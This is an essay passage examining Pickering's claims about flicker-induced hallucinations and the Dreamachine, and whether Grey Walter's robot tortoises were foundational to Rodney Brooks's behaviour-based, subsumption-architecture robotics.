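It was a rediscovery. Hewitt, Amaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, trace the first description to the physiologist Jan Purkinje, who in 1819 drew the patterns he saw when he waved his hand between a candle and his closed eyes. Researchers now usually use between 5 and 50 flashes a second. Most people see colours, grids, tunnels and spirals, and *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* adds that faces, people or scenes occasionally appear. Some of these reports may describe simpler patterns, since Hewitt and colleagues point out that a newcomer may call a checkerboard a brick wall. The main danger is a seizure in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which affects about one person in 10,000 over a lifetime.

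### Seeing what is not there

Pickering draws two conclusions from the patterns people see in flickering light. The first is that flicker "vividly problematised any notion of the brain as an organ of representation", because the lamp only goes on and off while the patterns spiral through space. The second is that brain and world are coupled, because the environment elicits the patterns and the brain does not choose to see them.

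The first conclusion doesn't follow. A map with a mistake on it is still a map, and we should expect a brain that represents the world to misrepresent it when it receives a very strange signal. Many philosophers think the possibility of error is what separates a representation from a mere effect. A person can be wrong about whether there is a spiral in the room in a way that smoke can't be wrong about fire.

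According to Hewitt and colleagues, Walter himself proposed that flicker disrupts the scan the brain uses to build its picture of the visual field. The disrupted scan produces a false picture, so his explanation assumes that producing pictures is part of what the brain does.

Some present-day neuroscientists hold a view with the same implication, called predictive processing. On this view, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the guess with the signals that arrive, and corrects it. A person sees the current best guess. A regular flash might upset the comparison and leave the brain with a guess that matches nothing outside. Hewitt and colleagues think this plausible, but acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out a specific version of the theory for flicker.

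An older mathematical model looks more favourable to Pickering at first. In the late 1970s Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan proposed that geometric hallucinations come from the wiring of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Nearby cells excite one another, more distant ones inhibit one another, and the competition can settle into stripes of activity. The tissue produces these stripes when a stimulus disturbs it, and they don't represent anything in the world, which makes the brain look like one of Pickering's performers.

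The model also has to explain why people see tunnels and spirals when the brain's own activity forms stripes. It does this with a map between the visual field and the cortex. If r is the distance of a point from the centre of gaze and θ is its direction, the point corresponds roughly to a place on the cortex with coordinates (ln r, θ). A stripe of activity where ln r is constant therefore looks like a circle, and one where θ is constant looks like a ray. A slanting stripe, where ln r = aθ + b, looks like the spiral r = e^(aθ + b).

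The model does not account for the honeycombs and lattices that many people report. Researchers who recorded from the visual cortex of mice during flicker also found standing waves instead of the pattern the model predicts.

In *Thalamocortical interactions reflecting the intensity of flicker light–induced visual hallucinatory phenomena*, Amaya, Nierhaus and Schmidt (2025) looked for the brain activity that accompanies the visions. They scanned 20 people with their eyes closed in darkness, under a lamp flashing regularly ten times a second, and under the same lamp flashing irregularly. Both kinds of flicker delivered the same amount of light, so any difference in their effects had to come from the rhythm. People saw much stronger shapes and movement under the regular flicker. They also showed more activity in higher visual areas, and stronger connections between those areas and part of the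 thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps to coordinate the cortex. The stronger the connections, the more intense the visions people reported.

Some of these higher areas normally respond to real shapes and motion. This fits the idea that flicker triggers the processes of ordinary seeing without the things that normally cause them, although a correlation in 20 people cannot settle how the visions arise. Amaya and colleagues suggest that the thalamus coordinates activity across the cortex, but they do not try to decide whether that activity represents anything.

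Pickering could fall back on the weaker claim that flicker shows the brain does much more than passively copy what is in front of it. That claim is true, and it may be all he means by "problematised". But it is fully compatible with predictive processing, which is a thoroughly representational theory.

### Brain and lamp

The conclusion about coupling is better supported. The visions depend on the timing of the flashes and stop soon after the lamp does. In an experiment from the first wave of research, the psychiatrist John Smythies doubled the flash rate partway through, and people saw the pattern become twice as fine. Amaya and colleagues found the same dependence under tighter control when they compared regular and irregular flashes.

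What people see in flickering light depends on the brain as well as the lamp. *From dots to faces* (2025) found that people's capacity for visual imagery predicted what they saw in Ganzflicker, which is flicker with a uniformly coloured field. Expectations may matter as well. Hewitt and colleagues describe a strobe that an American physician sold from 1959 as a way to reduce pain in surgery, and later tests found relief only in people who had been told to expect it. Since some people see dots and others see faces under the same lamp, "The external environment elicits this behaviour" is only a partial explanation.

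An ordinary strobe also couples brain and world in only one direction, because nothing the brain does changes the lamp. This is hardly the dance of agency that Pickering looks for elsewhere. His best example is a strobe whose flashes were controlled by feedback. The poet Allen Ginsberg sat in front of one the first time he took LSD, and wrote afterwards that he felt his soul being sucked away down the wires. Such a loop makes it much harder to say where the person stops and the apparatus begins, although the LSD presumably contributed to Ginsberg's experience.

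### The Dreamachine

Artists soon took up flicker outside the laboratory. The artist Brion Gysin, the writer William Burroughs and the technician Ian Sommerville made the Dreamachine, a strobe that people could build from household materials. *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* credits Walter's experiments in *The Living Brain* with inspiring it, whereas Hewitt and colleagues call Gysin's discovery independent. Both can be right, because Gysin said that he first had visions from flickering light in 1958, on a bus passing a row of sunlit trees, and he learned of Walter's work afterwards. The musician Tony Conrad also drew on *The Living Brain* in making *The Flicker* (1966), a film that alternates dark and light frames to produce hallucinations in its audience.

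The idea was still in use in 2022, when a British installation, also called Dreamachine, combined strobe light with music for tens of thousands of visitors. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* analysed what they wrote afterwards and found a wider range of experiences than laboratories had recorded, from simple patterns to scenes with a story and altered states of consciousness.

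Pickering takes this history to show that a view of the brain can turn into things that people build and do. It certainly shows that others took up Walter's technique. It is less clear that they also took up his view of the brain, because anyone can enjoy the visions without a theory of where they come from. Pickering describes Gysin's machine as a "performative substitute for the living-room TV", but Gysin may simply have thought that it showed better pictures than a television.

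## From the tortoises to behaviour-based robotics

Pickering calls Walter's tortoises "foundational" to the situated robotics he associates with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984. A situated robot responds to its current surroundings instead of working from an abstract description of them. Brooks's robots are also the best-known examples of behaviour-based robotics, in which engineers build a robot from simple links between sensing and acting.

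"Foundational" could mean that Brooks's robots resembled Walter's, that Walter influenced Brooks, or that robot builders passed the approach down without a break. There is good evidence of the resemblance and less of the influence, and most of the surviving evidence counts against an unbroken tradition.

### Brooks's layers

The mobile robots that Brooks reacted against used symbolic AI's approach of planning routes from a stored model. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) complained that they were excruciatingly slow, even with the most powerful computers available and in places their builders had specially prepared. The Stanford Cart took about 15 minutes to travel a metre, and moving shadows confused it.

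These robots could do nothing until their builders had every stage working, from sensing to planning to movement. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed dividing the work by what the robot should be able to do. He listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. At level 0 the robot avoids touching things, at level 1 it also wanders about, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Level 3 adds a map and planned routes, and level 4 adds the ability to notice changes. At the top three levels the robot reasons about objects and plans changes to the world.

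The engineer builds the layer for level 0 first, debugs it, and never alters it again. The next layer can read data inside the first and substitute its own, which Brooks called suppression. The lower layer keeps running, and if the higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the robot falls back on the simpler behaviour. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because higher layers can subsume the roles of lower ones.

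Each layer consists of small processors that share no memory and communicate by sending messages, which often get lost. One processor, the "avoid" module, treats every point the sonar detects as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. The module combines these forces with a pull in the direction the robot is trying to go, and sends a command to move if the resulting force is large enough.

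By 1991 Brooks was arguing that a robot could not obtain a complete model of its surroundings and did not need one to act competently. He had made the case more starkly in *Intelligence Without Representation*, an MIT memo from 1987 that became a journal article in 1991. There he recommended using the world as its own model, so that the robot checks its surroundings again instead of relying on a stored description that may be out of date.

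The 1986 design was less radical. In describing it, Brooks wrote that map making was "of crucial importance" for a robot meant to do useful work among people, and that the robot had to model the world in three dimensions. His architecture allowed representations, but it also let the robot move around safely without first being given a map.

### How close the resemblance is

Holland calls the tortoises the first behaviour-based robots and the first to use emergence, in which behaviour comes from simple parts interacting with one another and with their surroundings. The tortoise's apparent tidiness is an example. Brooks made emergence a defining feature of his own approach, along with giving robots bodies and having them respond to their immediate surroundings.

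Whether the tortoises were the first behaviour-based robots depends on how much a robot has to do to count as one. Boden describes a French toy dog, Philidog, that followed a torch at a Paris exhibition in 1929 and barked when the torch came too close to its nose. It too linked sensing directly to acting, and the bark gave it a second response. Boden sets such toys aside because their makers were not trying to model a nervous system. That is a good reason to call Walter's robots the first biologically inspired ones, but "behaviour-based" describes how a robot works, not what its maker intended. Holland's claim is safer if it rests on how the tortoise combined several behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles on the way to a lamp.

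Boden finds a closer likeness in how one behaviour overrides another. Around 1960, Walter used four reflex patterns, some "prepotent" over others, to explain how a tortoise got past an obstacle to a light. Boden considers this equivalent to the analysis behind subsumption. Interviewed by Jackson in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human*, Brooks described a similar order of priority. His first layer avoided obstacles and his second sought a target, and avoiding obstacles took priority when the two conflicted.

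The mechanisms differ, however. A tortoise does not respond to light while it deals with an obstacle, whereas the avoid module combines both demands, so the robot can steer round an object while still heading for its goal. In the 1986 design, higher layers also suppress lower ones, whereas in the tortoise the more basic reflex suppresses the search for light.

Elmer and Elsie also had no layers that an engineer could add or remove, because the same two valves and two relays produced all four patterns of behaviour. Taking out a valve would not have left a simpler tortoise that still worked. Walter came closer to Brooks's design with *Machina docilis*, because its learning circuit was a removable addition to a working tortoise. But he had to wire each new ability into the machine, while Brooks could write new modules in a programming language and run each layer on its own processor.

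Brooks thought this difference mattered. He wrote that Walter's experiments had been held back by the difficulty of building small robots with vacuum tubes and by the lack of a way to describe behaviour in terms of simpler components. Subsumption provided a way to do this. Boden's comparison therefore fits Walter's explanation of the tortoise better than it fits the circuit.

If Pickering wants an example of a robot that does without representations, Walter's tortoise is a better one than the robot Brooks described in 1986. The tortoise's photocell controls its motors almost directly, whereas the avoid module in Brooks's robot first calculates a force from the positions of everything the sonar has detected. Brooks also gave his modules variables that could hold data, and planned to add maps.

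### What Brooks took from Walter

Brooks knew Walter's work by 1991, when he cited *The Living Brain* and two of Walter's articles. He ranked the tortoises with the simpler imaginary robots in *Vehicles* (1984), a book by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, which was high praise for machines built more than thirty years earlier. But the comparison appears in a passage on the history and limits of cybernetics, where Brooks does not trace his own robots back to Walter.

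Brooks seems to have had an earlier connection to Walter's work. LeBouthillier (1999), in *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots*, reported that Brooks read *The Living Brain* as a child and built his own versions of its machines. In Jackson's account, Brooks tried at 14 to build a robotic tortoise from metal ice-cream tubs and scavenged electrical parts, but never got it to work. Jackson does not mention Walter, but a boy in the 1960s is unlikely to have thought of a robotic tortoise independently.

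Brooks had other inspirations besides Walter. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rodney Brooks*, he traced his interest in robots to two children's books dated 1961, one on electricity and the other on robots and "giant brains". He said he had mostly built the brains, because he knew he was not much good at mechanical things. One was an ice-cube tray in which an electric current slowly grew copper bridges between nails, so he could teach it simple connections.

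Brooks explains the design itself differently. In a 2018 blog post, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he recalled that by 1985 he had spent a decade on computer vision and robot planning, and was overwhelmed by mathematics for estimating how wrong his robots' picture of the world might be. He then began thinking about insects, which get around very well with few neurons, and reasoned that their evolution must have started from simple connections between perception and action. He dated behaviour-based robotics from the paper he wrote in 1985.

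Brooks wrote in 1991 that a number of people had started to worry about the problem around 1984, and he credited Agre and Chapman, and Rosenschein and Kaelbling, with related ideas. If several groups turned against detailed planning at about the same time, the slowness of existing robots explains it better than one researcher's childhood reading does. The tortoise may well have made it easier for Brooks to believe that a robot could work with very little inside it. But "foundational" implies more than that, namely that situated robotics would have lacked something essential without Walter.

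### Why Walter had few successors

Pickering explains the gap between Walter and Brooks by noting that Walter built the first tortoises at home and that cybernetics was not an established discipline with students who could carry on the work. It is therefore hard to read "foundational" as a claim about an unbroken tradition.

Walter's career in brain-wave research supports the explanation. According to Boden, he founded the EEG Society in 1943, and in 1947 he organised the first EEG congress and started the field's journal. British cyberneticians, by contrast, met in the Ratio Club, a dining club of about twenty people that barred professors and held its last regular meeting in 1955. Walter evidently knew how to establish a research field, but he did it for brain waves and not for robots. Working at home was only part of the problem, since the Burden institute's engineer built the surviving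 CORA, which had even less influence than the tortoises.

Boden also attributes the neglect to the newspaper publicity, which put off many scientists, including some of Walter's friends in the Ratio Club, and to his never having written a full account of what the tortoises meant for theory. Like Brooks, she blames the primitive electronics of the time as well, but valves cannot account for the whole delay. By about 1968 Walter was looking forward to using transistors to build something like "a small eager, active and rather intelligent beetle", more than fifteen years before behaviour-based robotics.

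Walter had the occasional follower, such as A. J. Angyan, who built tortoises that responded to combinations of a lamp, a flute and a whistle, and published an account of them in 1959. But most of the original machines disappeared. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* records that the ones shown at the Festival of Britain in 1951 went to auction, and that Walter's son Nicolas kept another in his London basement until 1995. By then Brooks's layered design was ten years old. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* calls the later robotics a "renaissance" of Walter's project, which fits because interest in it returned after a long absence.

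Brooks had the institutional support that Walter lacked for his robots. Both reviewers advised the journal to reject his 1986 paper, but the editor overruled them. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalled that subsumption "touched off a firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots. Brooks also had a large laboratory and doctoral students, among them Cynthia Breazeal, who built the sociable robot Kismet. This fits Pickering's view that an idea needs a place where people are trained to take it further.

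The revival also changed how people saw Walter. Boden thinks his reputation in cognitive science would be much weaker without late twentieth-century robotics. Holland wrote in 2003 that the tortoises had already provided the insights "towards which the new robotics community has been struggling for the last fifteen years". Roboticists would hardly have had to struggle if they had inherited those insights from Walter, so "anticipation", the word in Boden's title, is more accurate than "foundation". Popular accounts, such as Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*, are less careful about this distinction.

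In *Is the Network a Brain?*, a review of Pickering's book for *boundary 2*, Goodwin accepts that Pickering places Brooks's robots in the tortoises' tradition and outside symbolic AI. But he points out that early cybernetics also owed much to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through stimuli and learned responses and avoided talk of inner mental states. The researchers who turned to computer models of the mind were rebelling against that school. Goodwin finds it odd that an offshoot of behaviourism inspired a counterculture devoted to freedom.

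His point suggests another reason why Walter's machines had so little inside them. Psychologists were already explaining animal behaviour without appealing to inner pictures, and Walter had learned about conditioning from Pavlov's students. But this reason fits CORA better than the first tortoises, since Walter stressed that *Machina speculatrix* explored without waiting for anyone to operate it, even in the dark. Brooks came to his position through trouble with robots, so he and Walter could have arrived at similar designs for different reasons.

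### Robots since Pickering's book

Pickering wrote in 2010 that the two pictures of the brain were still visible in competing approaches to robotics. They have since become harder to separate. In his 2018 post, Brooks credited the behaviour-based approach with more than 20 million household robots, but he also described how self-driving cars rely on techniques for building a map while moving, to which he had contributed in 1985. He praised MIT's Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot that climbed stairs without cameras by correcting each leg as it slipped, and expected vision to improve it by showing it where to aim its feet. More recently, many roboticists have trained neural networks to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Such a network is a little like the tortoise in that nobody writes a map into it, but training may still produce internal states that represent objects. Other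 roboticists train world models, which predict what a robot's sensors would detect after a possible action. A robot that uses a world model to compare actions before moving is doing much the same thing that Craik thought an organism could do with a small-scale model in its head. It can still correct itself as it moves, as the tortoise did.
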